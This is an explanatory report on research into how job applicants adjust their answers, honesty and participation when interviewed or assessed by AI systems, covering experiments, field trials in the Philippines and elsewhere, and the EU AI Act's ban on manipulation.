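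People applying to join a research pool ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Entry depended on this ranking, so they had a reason to choose carefully. The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical traits, so totals ran from 10 (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) for someone who put them all first to 26 for someone who put them all last. The median was 18, the midpoint, for people expecting a human and 16 for people expecting an algorithm, which means the second group tended to rank the analytical traits higher.

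The Upwork test is the closest to ordinary hiring. The researchers posted two advertisements for an event planner that differed only in whether they promised an AI or a human assessor. They couldn't guarantee that the freelancers invited to each job were alike, and the difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The application form also asked people outright whether they were more analytical or intuitive, which could have made them think about that choice more than a normal interview would.

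People try to look better for human assessors too. In another study, participants described how they approached tasks. Those who weren't told about any assessment rated their analytical thinking at 5.42 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.60 for those expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for those expecting an AI. If the first figure is roughly accurate, people distorted their answers more than twice as much for the AI as for the human.

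Participants in that study answered again at least four days later, some for a different kind of assessor. The researchers then imagined an employer that accepts anyone scoring above 6, and calculated that 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns. The figure probably exaggerates the effect, because people's answers vary from day to day and some would have crossed the cut-off even with the same assessor.

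On the study's exploratory questions, people expecting an AI also presented themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks and less attentive to ethical and social considerations. If later studies confirm this, it could matter a good deal to someone hiring a designer or a nurse.

Familiarity with AI may not remove the effect. In the study of an imagined job application, which used a representative sample of Americans, the effect didn't clearly depend on how much people knew about AI, how much they liked it or how often they used it. It was stronger among younger people, and the researchers could no longer detect it above about age 62.

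The evidence from people in ordinary hiring processes is weaker. Equalture, a company that assesses job applicants with games, surveyed 1,421 applicants after their assessments. It hadn't told them whether a human or an algorithm assessed them, but on average they thought an algorithm was more likely. Applicants who suspected an algorithm more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in reported adjustment. It might not have caused even that much, because people who try hard to work out what an assessment rewards may be more likely both to suspect an algorithm and to adjust their behaviour.

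The Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, adds that the start-up's software doesn't use AI. Some applicants may therefore have adapted to an AI that the start-up wasn't using. They may still have been right that an algorithm was involved, since a program that automatically scores a game could count as one.

### What an announcement does

An employer can influence candidates simply by telling them that an AI will judge them. This complicates any rule that requires disclosure, even if the announcement is true and candidates have a right to hear it. Saying nothing also influences candidates, because they will guess, as Equalture's applicants did.

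Employers have more control over what candidates conclude from the announcement. In one experiment, Goergen and colleagues tested this by asking some people to consider whether their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and to write down reasons. These people ranked the analytical traits about as low as people expecting a human did, with a median of 20 in both groups. The median was 18 among people who expected an algorithm and received no such prompt.

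A second experiment used a stronger message. Participants were told that people who think algorithms can't process emotions and intuition are mistaken, and were asked why an algorithm might be able to focus on these qualities. This time their median was 21, higher than the 20 for people expecting a human and the 19 for those expecting an algorithm without the message. Both experiments support the researchers' explanation, because changing the belief changed the answers. They also suggest that an employer could steer candidates towards whichever qualities it liked by choosing how to describe its AI.

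In an article for managers, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership as *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, the researchers advise employers to say clearly that their AI "can and does value diverse traits". This is good advice only if the system's scoring rewards those traits. If it counts keywords about data and logic, the message would lead candidates who trust it to give answers that lower their scores.

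Many employers promise that a human will make the final decision. In another of the experiments, some people learned that an AI would assess them in the first stages and a human would decide at the end. Their median was 19, compared with 18 for people assessed only by an AI and 20 for those assessed only by a human. Involving a human reduced the effect but did not remove it, presumably because candidates still had to satisfy the AI first.

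The researchers suggest training recruiters to compensate for the remaining effect, but it is hard to see how a recruiter would do this for an individual candidate. Someone who stresses their analytical side may be adapting to the AI or may just be analytical, and marking down everyone who sounds analytical would penalise candidates who were telling the truth.

Most people in the experiments changed their emphasis a little, and many of them could have done so without saying anything false. These results support a more modest claim than de Bellis's statement, quoted in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), that "we become what we believe AI wants to see".

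### Embellishing for an unexplained AI

*From Opacity to Transparency*, by Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, suggests that candidates in recorded video interviews also make more things up when they know that an AI will evaluate them but don't know how. The evidence comes from eight studies, including two main experiments and a test with a real paid job.

In the first experiment, 466 people applied for an imaginary management job and recorded answers to two questions, including what they would do about a mistake nobody else had noticed. One group expected a human evaluator, another expected an AI, and a third expected an AI and received an explanation of how it worked. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, the third group was told that the system would look for facial expressions, verbal sentiment and specific keywords, and would rate teamwork, job-related abilities,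 work style and personality.

Afterwards, people rated how far they agreed that they had, for example, invented accomplishments or borrowed other people's experiences. On a seven-point scale, those who faced the unexplained AI scored 0.45 points higher for this kind of faking than those expecting a human. They also scored 0.45 points lower for honest self-promotion, such as mentioning relevant experience, and became more stressed. People who received the explanation didn't differ significantly from those expecting a human on any of the three measures.

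Lakhiwal told the university that "a lot of embellishment was happening". The increase was real, but the average for the unexplained AI was only about 2 out of 7, compared with about 1.5 after the explanation. People may have underreported their lies, but these averages suggest that a minority invented things or a larger number stretched the truth a little, not that most candidates made up their careers.

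One limitation of these results is that nobody was applying for a real job. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers raised the bonus for a good interview from $4 to $12. They then recruited people for a paid writing task and offered them the chance to apply for a second job, which paid $50 for designing a flyer. 398 people recorded interviews, knowing that there were 100 places. The job was small and online, but candidates could gain real work by lying.

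The results were similar. People facing the unexplained AI reported 0.42 points more faking than those expecting a human, and the explanation reduced this by 0.33 points. Candidates who don't know how an AI judges their answers may try everything they think could help. This test also included a group who expected a human and received the explanation. It made no significant difference to them, which fits the researchers' view that people already have a rough idea of what human interviewers want.

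The explanation may also have worked partly as a warning, because candidates who hear that a system will examine their facial expressions may assume it can tell when they are lying. The experiments don't separate this effect from the one already described.

To check the candidates' own reports, the researchers asked 398 evaluators, most with interviewing experience, to judge one candidate each. The evaluators read the candidate's earlier writing sample, then watched the interview and rated how much the candidate seemed to be inventing. Their ratings averaged 3.55 out of 7 for candidates facing the unexplained AI, 3.05 for those facing the explained AI and 2.92 for those expecting a human. The evaluators also thought candidates facing the unexplained AI interviewed worse than those expecting a human (d = 0.41), so faking didn't help them much with these evaluators.

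Human interviewers usually have more trouble detecting impression management. In earlier research, they detected only 13% to 23% of candidates' tactics. The evaluators here probably did better because the writing samples let them compare what candidates said with what they had already done. An employer could do the same by giving interviewers a short work sample before they watch a recording.

The AI did worse than the human evaluators. In the first experiment, the interview platform gave each candidate an "affinity" score out of 100, meant to measure qualities such as politeness, trustworthiness and cooperation. People facing the unexplained AI admitted the most lying but had the highest average score, 61.4, compared with 56.8 for each of the other two groups.

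This failure is less surprising given that the platform calculated the score from facial movements, such as raised eyebrows and cheek movements, which can't show whether a story is true. An AI that reads transcripts and asks for evidence might do better, at least against empty boasts like those in Stuart and colleagues' tests.

Adding a human reviewer may not solve the problem. In a second experiment, 932 people evaluated the recordings, and half of them saw the AI's scores. Those who saw the scores relied on them and discounted their own judgment. The explanation had still made candidates more honest, but it did less to correct these evaluators' ratings because the AI's scores couldn't distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones. Employers could have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the score.

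### Warnings against lying

Explaining an assessment encourages honesty indirectly, while a warning does so openly. Suppose a candidate gains B from a lie that succeeds and loses C if the employer catches it, and thinks the chance of getting caught is p. On average, the lie pays if:

(1 − p)B > pC

This is equivalent to p < B / (B + C). If the gain and the loss are equal, for example, a candidate expects to gain from lying as long as they think the chance of getting caught is under 50%.

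Telling candidates "we can detect dishonest answers" is meant to raise p, the chance they see of being caught, and telling them "we disqualify anyone who lies" is meant to raise C, the penalty they expect. A moral appeal is meant to make them unwilling to lie even when lying would help them. All three depend on what candidates believe, so a false warning can work as well as a true one until candidates learn that it is false.

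An experiment published in 2016 tested warnings against faking on 173 Canadian students in mock interviews for a job selling insurance. Human interviewers asked the questions, and the three best candidates won $50 each. One group heard that interviewers could identify dishonest answers, another heard a moral appeal, a third heard a combined warning about detection and consequences, and the rest heard no warning. Afterwards, all the students reported how much they had faked.

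Only the plain detection warning clearly reduced faking. Students who heard it reported exaggerating and fabricating answers less than students who heard no warning, and they felt less able to deceive the interviewer. The warnings didn't measurably increase anxiety or make the interview seem less fair, although groups of about 43 people were too small to rule out modest effects.

The evidence for the detection warning isn't strong either. The result for exaggeration (p = 0.04) passes the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that a warning might increase faking. The combined warning had no clear effect, which is odd because it mentioned detection too. It told students that honest answers would keep them in the running, and the researchers suggested that a threat of disqualification might have worked better.

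Less is known about warnings from AI interviewers. *Do job candidates fake to AI?* (2025) found that people intended to fake more with an AI interviewer than with a human one, and that this was linked to how well they thought each could detect faking. The size of the effect depended on how conscientious people were and on whether the head of human resources or the chief executive had issued a warning. If candidates lie to an AI because they doubt it will notice, a warning about detection addresses that doubt. But many people who intend to fake may not go through with it, and others may fake without planning to, so a test of intentions can't establish how well a warning works in an interview.

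A warning can be a bluff even when the employer does check answers, if the check can't detect what the employer says it will. An employer using the platform from Lakhiwal and colleagues' experiment couldn't honestly say that its AI detected lies, because the scores didn't distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. An employer that repeats a supplier's untested claim to candidates may sincerely believe it, but still has no good reason to think it is true.

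The detection warning in the 2016 experiment may have been mostly a bluff, since human interviewers are so poor at spotting faking. The result is therefore weak support for recommending honest warnings. A truthful warning, such as "we notice about a fifth of exaggerations", would probably deter fewer people and might even encourage some to exaggerate.

Employers can avoid the problem by warning candidates about checks they can carry out. "We confirm qualifications with the awarding body before making an offer" is specific and easy to make true. "We check answers" is more misleading if the employer checks only one candidate in 50. That employer could say it checks a random sample. These warnings cover facts on record, so they do little to deter candidates from exaggerating their teamwork or inventing a disagreement with a colleague.

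Bluffs also deter only the candidates who believe them, so better-informed candidates remain free to lie. This could widen the gap between honest and dishonest candidates' scores. Bluffing is a particular problem for a system that interviews thousands of people, because candidates can learn from each other that nobody gets caught.

### Friendly chatbots and lifelike faces

An employer might prefer to encourage openness by making the interviewer feel safe to talk to. In health interviews, people have sometimes disclosed more to a virtual interviewer when they believed no human was operating it. Some students opened up to InterviewBot for a similar reason, though job candidates have more cause to be careful.

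In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) tested whether a chatbot could reduce socially desirable answers, those that make a person look good by conventional standards. They studied 45 real candidates for two positions at a bank and 114 other professionals in Serbia and Montenegro. Everyone filled in a personality questionnaire and then talked to a text chatbot, which asked at least 15 open questions and inferred their personality from the answers.

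The researchers compared the candidates with similar professionals who weren't applying for anything, since the candidates had more reason to make themselves look good. They found that the chatbot's scores were less prone to this bias than the questionnaire's. This may be because someone who wants to seem conscientious can tick "strongly agree" on a questionnaire, but has to think of something convincing to write when a chatbot asks how they organise their work.

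Two features of the study limit what this result shows. The study compared a chatbot with a questionnaire, so it provides no evidence on whether people are more honest with a chatbot than with a human interviewer. The researchers also told the bank's candidates that results from the psychometric tests would go into reports used to suggest later interview questions. Some candidates may have concluded that the questionnaire mattered more than the chatbot, and put less effort into impressing the chatbot.

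A score can also show little social desirability bias because it doesn't measure much. A random number would show none. The chatbot's scores agreed fairly well with the questionnaire's on traits such as extraversion, but they didn't significantly predict people's education or job level. The questionnaire's scores for conscientiousness and openness predicted these better. An employer that switched to this chatbot could therefore get less flattering answers and still learn less about its candidates.

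Interface design may matter as much as the use of AI. In *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*, Suen and Hung (2024) compared four versions of a recorded video interview in a field study of real job applicants. Different AI interfaces raised or lowered both honest and deceptive impression management, and one seemed to reduce anxiety. The measurements were self-reported, and applicants may be less candid when a real job is at stake. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that all AI interviews affect honesty in the same way.

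Candidates may also react to the apparent race or sex of a lifelike avatar. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) had 215 people in Britain, Germany and the United States take part in a simulated interview for a customer support job. A photorealistic avatar asked four questions and could follow up on unclear or very short answers. It appeared to share the participant's race and sex, only one of the two, or neither. Each participant then watched the avatar that had interviewed them deliver a polite, scripted rejection.

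Trust in the interviewer was high in all four groups before the rejection. Afterward, people whose avatar was of a different race were more likely to think that ethnic bias had affected how the interviewer treated them. People who shared only their race or only their sex with the avatar thought the process less fair than people who shared both or neither. A simple preference for similar interviewers does not easily explain this, because people who shared one trait should then have thought the process fairer than people who shared none.

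All participants received the same decision, so these differences reflect how fair the process felt, not how fair it was. The experiment also didn't measure honesty, and a candidate could lie to an avatar they considered fair. An employer therefore can't use these fairness ratings to judge whether candidates give an avatar accurate answers.

These results are a poor argument for matching avatars to candidates. Matching would require an employer to collect or guess each person's race and sex, then use them to change how the interview feels, probably without the candidate noticing. Matching only race or only sex could also make the interview seem less fair. A simple icon would avoid the need to choose a race and sex for the avatar, although candidates might still react to the voice. Lau and colleagues cite an experiment in which the apparent gender of a chatbot's voice affected applicants'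 language, their confidence and the ratings interviewers gave them. If that finding holds up, the choice of voice can affect candidates' scores as well as their comfort.

### Whether people lie more to machines

Studies of whether AI makes people more or less honest compare it with different alternatives, so their findings may not conflict. Lakhiwal and colleagues compared an AI evaluator with a human one, and found that people faked more for the AI unless they were told how it worked. Dukanovic and Krpan compared a chatbot with a tick-box questionnaire, and found less faking with the chatbot. A candidate might exaggerate more to a chatbot than to a person, but less than on a questionnaire.

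The studies also cover different kinds of dishonesty. People invent accomplishments to gain something, but they often hide illness, debt or failure because they are embarrassed. A machine may reduce the embarrassment without reducing the gain. A candidate could therefore tell a friendly AI interviewer about an invented leadership award, then about a period of depression they would have hidden from a recruiter. The invented award would mislead the employer, and the disclosure could harm the candidate. An employer that measured "openness" as a single quality might count both as improvements.

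Another difference is what people think the AI can do. Candidates have less reason to be honest if they believe it will miss a lie, and more if they believe it reads faces or checks records. These beliefs will probably change as AI improves and candidates gain experience with it, so results from a few years ago may not hold. Lakhiwal and colleagues' examples of what interview platforms told candidates date from early 2022, before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

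In a better test, researchers would randomly assign applicants for ordinary jobs to a human or an AI interviewer and ask about facts they could later check, such as qualifications, dates of employment and the size of a team. They would need to tell applicants about the checks only after the interview, because announcing them earlier would act as a warning. This would mean withholding information from people trying to get a job, so the researchers would have to make sure that nobody lost an offer because of what the study found.

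## What field trials and candidates' accounts show

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a large trial that randomly assigned real applicants to a human or an AI interviewer, but didn't check whether anyone lied. The two economists worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms.

### Human and AI interviewers in the Philippines

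Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month, well above the local minimum wage, and a sample job description lists shifts starting at 8 or 10 in the evening. The company randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. It assigned 40,103 to interviews with an AI voice agent called Anna and 13,557 to interviews with human recruiters, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose between the two.

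Anna and the recruiters worked from the same guide, which had up to 14 topics, such as commuting, pay and past jobs, and both could adapt their follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants who completed it then took a test of English and analytical skills. In both cases, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

In this last step, recruiters in the human-interview group judged candidates they had interviewed, while those in the AI group knew the candidates only from a recording and a transcript. The trial therefore changed both who conducted the interview and whether the recruiter judging it had taken part. Recruiters may judge conversations they took part in more kindly or more harshly.

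The table follows applicants from one stage to the next. The last row gives the number still employed after a month as a share of the number who started.

| Stage | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer, out of all applicants | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Accepted, out of those with an offer | 92.14% | 93.64% |
| Started work, out of those who accepted | 73.14% | 68.75% |
| Still employed after a month, out of those who started | 81.9% | 82.0% |

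In the AI group, 6.62% of all applicants started work, compared with 5.63% in the human group, and 5.42% were still employed after a month, compared with 4.62%. AI interviews thus raised starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. They also raised offers by 12%, or about ten more per 1,000 applicants.

The retention figure counts everyone who applied, so it rose because more people received offers and turned up for work. Among people who started, those interviewed by AI were no more likely to stay for a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that AI-interviewed candidates were 6% more likely to stay. This figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up, although the piece describes it as covering only those who started.

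The evidence for the rise in offers is strong, but it is less certain that people who accepted were more likely to start the job, because each recruiter handled many applicants. When Jabarian and Henkel adjust for this and for differences between applicants, the gap in starting rates is about 3.5 percentage points, which could plausibly be due to chance.

The results surprised the company's recruiters, only 15% of whom had expected AI interviews to lead to more offers. Jabarian and Henkel add in a revised version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist after the study ended.

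### How the conversations differed

To find out why AI interviews led to more offers, the researchers used a language model to classify the transcripts. Anna covered 6.78 topics on average and the recruiters 5.53. Half of Anna's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews.

Much of this difference may come from how the two handled unsuitable applicants. Recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the office, while Anna ended about 7% of hers for that reason. An interviewer that rarely stops early will cover more topics, but it will also keep some applicants whom a recruiter would have turned away, and a few of them may get offers. Full interviews, which covered at least eight topics and ended naturally, made up 42% of Anna's interviews and 39% of the recruiters'.

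The comparison also appears to use 1,891 interviews by human recruiters and about 27,000 by AI. The human interviews cover only 14% of the applications assigned to human recruiters, so their transcripts may not be typical of how recruiters interview.

The researchers then looked at how applicants spoke. In human interviews, offers were more common when the conversation had more exchanges and the applicant used a richer vocabulary. They were less common when the applicant asked more questions or often said things like "okay" and "mhm". AI interviews generally had more of the features linked to offers and fewer of those linked to rejection. In *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, published by Poets&Quants for Execs, Jabarian said that the AI "shifts the interaction toward the strongest positive signals".

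Anna influenced candidates by changing how they talked, and recruiters liked the result. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that he interprets this as "improved signal extraction", meaning that the AI drew out information that was already there. He may be right, since a patient interviewer could get a fuller answer from an applicant who would otherwise mumble. But the analysis identifies the features that recruiters reward, which aren't necessarily the ones that make someone good at the job.

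Whether the fall in applicants' questions harmed them depends on why they asked fewer. The researchers treat these questions as a weak signal, but applicants use them to find out things like whether there is transport home at five in the morning. The company's own scoring guide also gives the top mark to people who ask relevant questions. Applicants lost nothing if Anna explained things so clearly that nobody needed to ask, but if they felt there was no point in asking a machine, they may have accepted jobs they understood less well.

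### Controlled variance

In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel describe Anna's advantage as "controlled variance", meaning that its interviews were more structured and consistent than the recruiters' but still responded to the individual applicant. An unsigned blog post, *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, gives figures from a January 2026 version of the study. The order of Anna's topics had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.33 for the recruiters, and its questions stayed closer to the guide's wording.

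Consistency helps because differences between interviewers add noise to the scores. The share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between applicants is:

V(applicants) / [V(applicants) + V(interviewers) + V(other)]

V is the variance, a measure of spread, from each source. If the three variances are 4, 2 and 2, half of the variation in scores comes from differences between applicants. If a more consistent interviewer cuts the second variance to 0.5, that share rises to 4/6.5, or about 62%.

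A consistent interviewer can still have considerable influence. If Anna added exactly one point to everybody's score, the variance would not change. A system that flattered every applicant in the same way, or always mentioned the pay before the hours, could also have low variance.

### Matching, information or persuasion

Jabarian and Henkel think the extra offers came mainly from better information. The wider range of topics supports this, but the scores fit that explanation less well. A more informative interview should help recruiters separate strong applicants from weak ones, which would normally spread the scores out. Among people who applied in person, the lowest score was rarer after AI interviews (15% versus 28%) and the middle score more common (68% versus 54%), while the top score hardly changed. Recruiters also gave AI interviews less weight than their own interviews when deciding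 on offers, and relied more on the English test. Perhaps they gave a middle score when they were unsure about an applicant.

Better matching could also explain why people who accepted were more likely to start. If Anna described the job more fully, unsuitable applicants could have dropped out before accepting. But better-matched workers should also be less likely to leave in the first few weeks, and the workers Anna interviewed were not. The reasons for leaving were similar too, with about 59% of leavers in each group going by choice.

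The extra starts might have little to do with the conversation. Among successful remote applicants, the median wait between the interview and the offer decision was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted. Call-centre applicants often apply to several companies at once, and some had probably taken other jobs by the time PSG made its offer. Those who still accepted may have been keener or had fewer alternatives.

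There is little sign that Anna persuaded people to take the job. Its instructions were to follow the recruiters' guide, and applicants accepted offers slightly less often after talking to it, though this could be chance. This evidence isn't decisive, because more than 90% of people accepted either way, which left little room for an increase. A good impression of the company could also have made people who had already accepted more likely to turn up. The trial didn't measure how much applicants wanted the job before and after the interview, so it can't rule this out.

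Researchers could separate these explanations by asking applicants, before and after the interview, how much they want the job and what they think the hours and pay are. Persuasion would make applicants want the job more without necessarily improving their knowledge of it, whereas better matching requires them to understand it better. Researchers could also randomise whether the AI gives applicants a sales pitch or a plain description of the job.

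To test the recruiters' part in the result, a company could have people who conducted none of the interviews score all of them from transcripts edited to hide who asked the questions. It could also send every offer after the same delay and choose by lottery which borderline applicants get one. If AI-interviewed people still started the job more often, better selection by recruiters couldn't be the reason. Following everyone for a year instead of a month would show whether people who had been talked into the job later regretted it.

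### Choosing an AI interviewer is not consent to influence

In the group that could choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. The page where remote applicants chose said that they could schedule the AI call "at your convenience", while a human interview would depend on when the recruiter was free. It gave no other information about the difference, so the 78% is probably not good evidence for an employer that applicants are happy for an AI to interview them, including whatever influence comes with that.

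Many applicants were therefore probably choosing an earlier or easier appointment. In a follow-up survey, 77% of those who expected AI to help them at work had picked Anna, but so had 65% of those who expected AI to hurt them. This comparison includes only 186 people, but many applicants who distrusted AI still seem to have found it the more practical option. To measure a preference for AI itself, the company would have to offer both interviewers in the same time slots.

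Even a strong preference for the AI wouldn't amount to consent to its influence. If PSG later instructed Anna to make night shifts sound attractive, it could leave the choice page unchanged, and just as many applicants might choose the AI. They wouldn't have agreed to that influence, because they wouldn't have been told about it.

Applicants assigned directly to Anna had no such choice. Their invitations were identical to those for human interviews, so they learned that the interviewer was an AI when the call began. Anna introduced itself as an AI recruiter, said that a human would review the recording and make the decision, and asked, "Does that sound OK?" A yes at that point shows that the applicant is willing to continue, but it is weak evidence of anything more, because the applicant is already on the phone with the employer and knows of no alternative.

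In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant said they were unwilling to talk to an AI, and the call ended. Jabarian and Henkel don't report whether these people could speak to a human instead. If refusing meant losing the chance of a job, those who stayed on the line weren't entirely free to refuse.

The 5% figure probably misses some refusals, because it includes only people who openly objected to the AI. Applicants said they were unavailable in 14% of AI interviews and 9% of human ones, and seemed distracted or uninterested in 12% and 7% respectively. Some may have found it easier to make an excuse than to say they didn't want to talk to a machine, although Anna may also have called at worse times. Another 7% of AI interviews ended because the system froze, crashed or kept repeating itself, so it is even harder to know what those applicants wanted.

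### When most people don't finish

Far more people dropped out when the AI interview was longer. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested a system made by micro1, a recruitment platform where two of them work. Applicants for junior technical jobs had to complete a 30- to 40-minute conversation, sometimes with a coding task, and only about a quarter of those invited did.

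In the first of two experiments, 1,108 of 4,323 applicants finished the AI interview. For each of them, the researchers randomly decided whether the recruiter would see only the résumé and a score based on it, or also a report on the interview. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. Of the candidates shortlisted with the help of a report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

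This comparison is fair because everyone in it had completed the AI interview. It suggests that the report contains useful information, although the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. The result applies only to people willing to finish, so it can't show how well the interview would assess the three-quarters who didn't.

The second experiment tested the interview as part of an ordinary hiring process with 34,493 applicants. Finalists from the AI process passed the hiring manager's interview 20 percentage points more often than those from the usual process, but the AI process had already removed everyone who wouldn't spend half an hour talking to an AI interviewer. Aka and colleagues accept that they can't tell how much of the difference comes from better information about applicants and how much from selecting more motivated people. The estimate is also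 too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Their data on later employment suggest that motivation matters. Five months after the AI interview, 23% of those who had passed but not been shortlisted reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had failed and 16% of those who never finished. Finishing the interview was more closely associated with finding a new job than passing it was. People who finish may be looking harder for work. Some who don't finish may be less interested, while others may already have a job, have children to look after or lack a quiet room.

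The AI also seemed to catch exaggeration. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who finished had listed a required skill, such as the programming language JavaScript, in which the AI found no ability. An expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgments about whether candidates had shown a skill. But the expert watched the same interviews, so if a candidate who used a skill every day at work had frozen at a confusing question, both the AI and the expert would have concluded that the candidate hadn't shown it.

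Recruiters probably wouldn't notice such a question. The report shows them a rating for each skill and an overall score, and they usually don't open the linked video and transcript.

Aka and colleagues conclude that AI interviews shift the burden of screening from firms to applicants. In the first experiment, applicants together spent somewhere between 550 and 740 hours on completed interviews for four advertised roles. An employer paying a recruiter to conduct those interviews would have had a reason to hold fewer.

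### Recorded interviews and who judges them

Requiring an interview can put people off even when no AI is involved. In the field experiment by Avery and colleagues, 3,296 people in the United States applied for real jobs as programmers, web designers or content creators. The researchers randomly chose whether to invite each applicant to a recorded audio or video interview, a live online interview with a person, or no interview. They also varied whether an AI or humans would assess the recordings.

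Recorded interviews reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, or about 53%. Live interviews reduced it by 17 points, or 20%. These figures imply that about 85% of applicants continued with no interview, 68% with a live one and 40% with a recorded one. The figure for live interviews is less precise because only 94 people were in that group. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, and the recorded format deterred some of the best-qualified applicants.

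The 53% figure measures the effect of asking people to record themselves, whether a human or an AI would assess the recording. In the recorded groups, humans were to assess the recordings of 1,251 people and an AI those of the other 1,284, so the figure is not a refusal rate for AI.

Among applicants who completed the interviews, the commercial AI tool's scores predicted success in the job market a year later at least twice as well as the scores of professional recruiters, who were swayed by the time of day and the applicant's first answer. The AI also scored women and members of under-represented racial minorities higher than the recruiters did, and its shortlists contained over 10 percentage points more women.

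So the same process deterred women at one stage and favoured them at the next. An employer looking only at the AI's shortlist might conclude that a problem had been solved, even though some of the women it wanted had already dropped out. Success was also measured by whether people had jobs and how senior they were, not by how well they did the work.

The available figures on refusal measure such different things that they can't be averaged.

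| Setting | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Phone interview in the Philippines | 5% | AI calls that ended after the applicant objected to the AI |
| Aka and colleagues | About 75% | Invited applicants who didn't finish a 30 to 40-minute AI interview |
| Avery and colleagues | 53% | Fall in continuation caused by a recorded interview, with AI or human assessment |
| Careerminds survey in Britain | 11.2% | Workers who expected to withdraw from an AI interview |

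The survey figure is a prediction about an imaginary situation, and the 75% includes people who would have ignored any further request. In the Monash experiment, about 15% of applicants stopped even when there was no interview. To find out how many people object to AI in particular, an employer would have to offer some applicants an equally long and convenient interview with a human.

### What candidates say about it

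Drop-out and hiring rates don't show what the interview was like for candidates. In the Philippines, PSG sent a survey to 19,200 applicants, and 14% completed it. On average, those interviewed by Anna were about as satisfied as those interviewed by a person and found the interview no more stressful, but they thought it less natural. In the AI group, 3.3% said the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6% of the human group. That is encouraging, though the difference may partly reflect that people find it harder to imagine a machine being prejudiced.

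The survey also invited comments, and about 45% of those from the AI group described a comfortable or positive experience, compared with 19% from the human group. One applicant liked how clearly the AI spoke. Another called it useful but wrote that it sometimes "doesn't fully understand me". Someone else complained that the line kept cutting out and the interviewer moved on before they had answered, which could happen with either kind of interviewer.

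Zhao and Wei describe a theory that applicants judge a selection procedure partly by whether it gives them a chance to show what they can do. An applicant whose answer the AI mishears loses that chance. The applicant may also simplify the answer so that the system will recognise it, in which case the transcript would record only the simpler version.

These comments are probably more positive than applicants' overall experience. People who hung up on Anna had little reason to fill in the company's survey, and applicants who still wanted the job may have hesitated to criticise the employer. To test whether this hesitation affected the answers, Jabarian and Henkel sent some surveys before the hiring decision and others after it. The answers were similar, so applicants' fear of harming their chances doesn't seem to have affected what they said much. The researchers had no comparable check for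 people who never replied.

Other applicants go ahead without being comfortable, as a third of the workers in the Careerminds survey expected to do. An employer would count all of them as willing, so low refusal rates can mean either that applicants don't mind the AI or that they need the job too much to object.

Applicants also try to judge their chances from the interview format. Avery and colleagues asked more than 600 people interested in their advertised jobs about hypothetical hiring processes. Without being told, people assumed that an employer using recorded interviews had invited more candidates than one using live interviews, so they expected more competition. They also thought recorded interviews were less fair. An employer could correct the guess about numbers by saying how many people it had invited, which might keep some good applicants from giving up.

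Candidates make the same kind of guesses during the interview. One applicant in the Philippines wrote that some of the questions seemed likely to affect their application, and hoped that nobody would discriminate against them for how they spoke English. Jabarian and Henkel don't say whether this person's interviewer was a human or an AI, and it may well have been a human. The worry resembles the one behind the AI assessment effect.

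A single comment like this can reveal a problem that a trial wasn't designed to measure, but not how many people share it. Researchers could find out more by playing applicants their own recordings and asking where they had held something back or changed an answer to suit the interviewer. Someone independent of the employer should ask these questions, and the researchers would need to include people who ended the call early. Applicants can only report the influence they noticed, so the researchers would also have to vary the interviewer's wording at random and see which answers changed.

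## What the law requires employers to disclose, ask and avoid

Candidates can't report influence they never noticed, so they depend partly on what the law forbids and what it makes employers tell them. The rules vary widely. The European Union has a broad AI statute, the AI Act of 2024, alongside its data-protection law. In the United States, states and cities have written most of the rules on AI in hiring, so an employer that recruits in several places may have to follow several sets of rules.

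### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain practices, including manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities. These two bans have applied since 2 February 2025, although *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed many other duties. A large company that breaks the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

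The manipulation ban covers a practice only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Material distortion of behaviour.** The technique aims to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or has that effect. The impairment must be appreciable and must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
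3. **Significant harm.** The decision harms them or someone else significantly, or is reasonably likely to.

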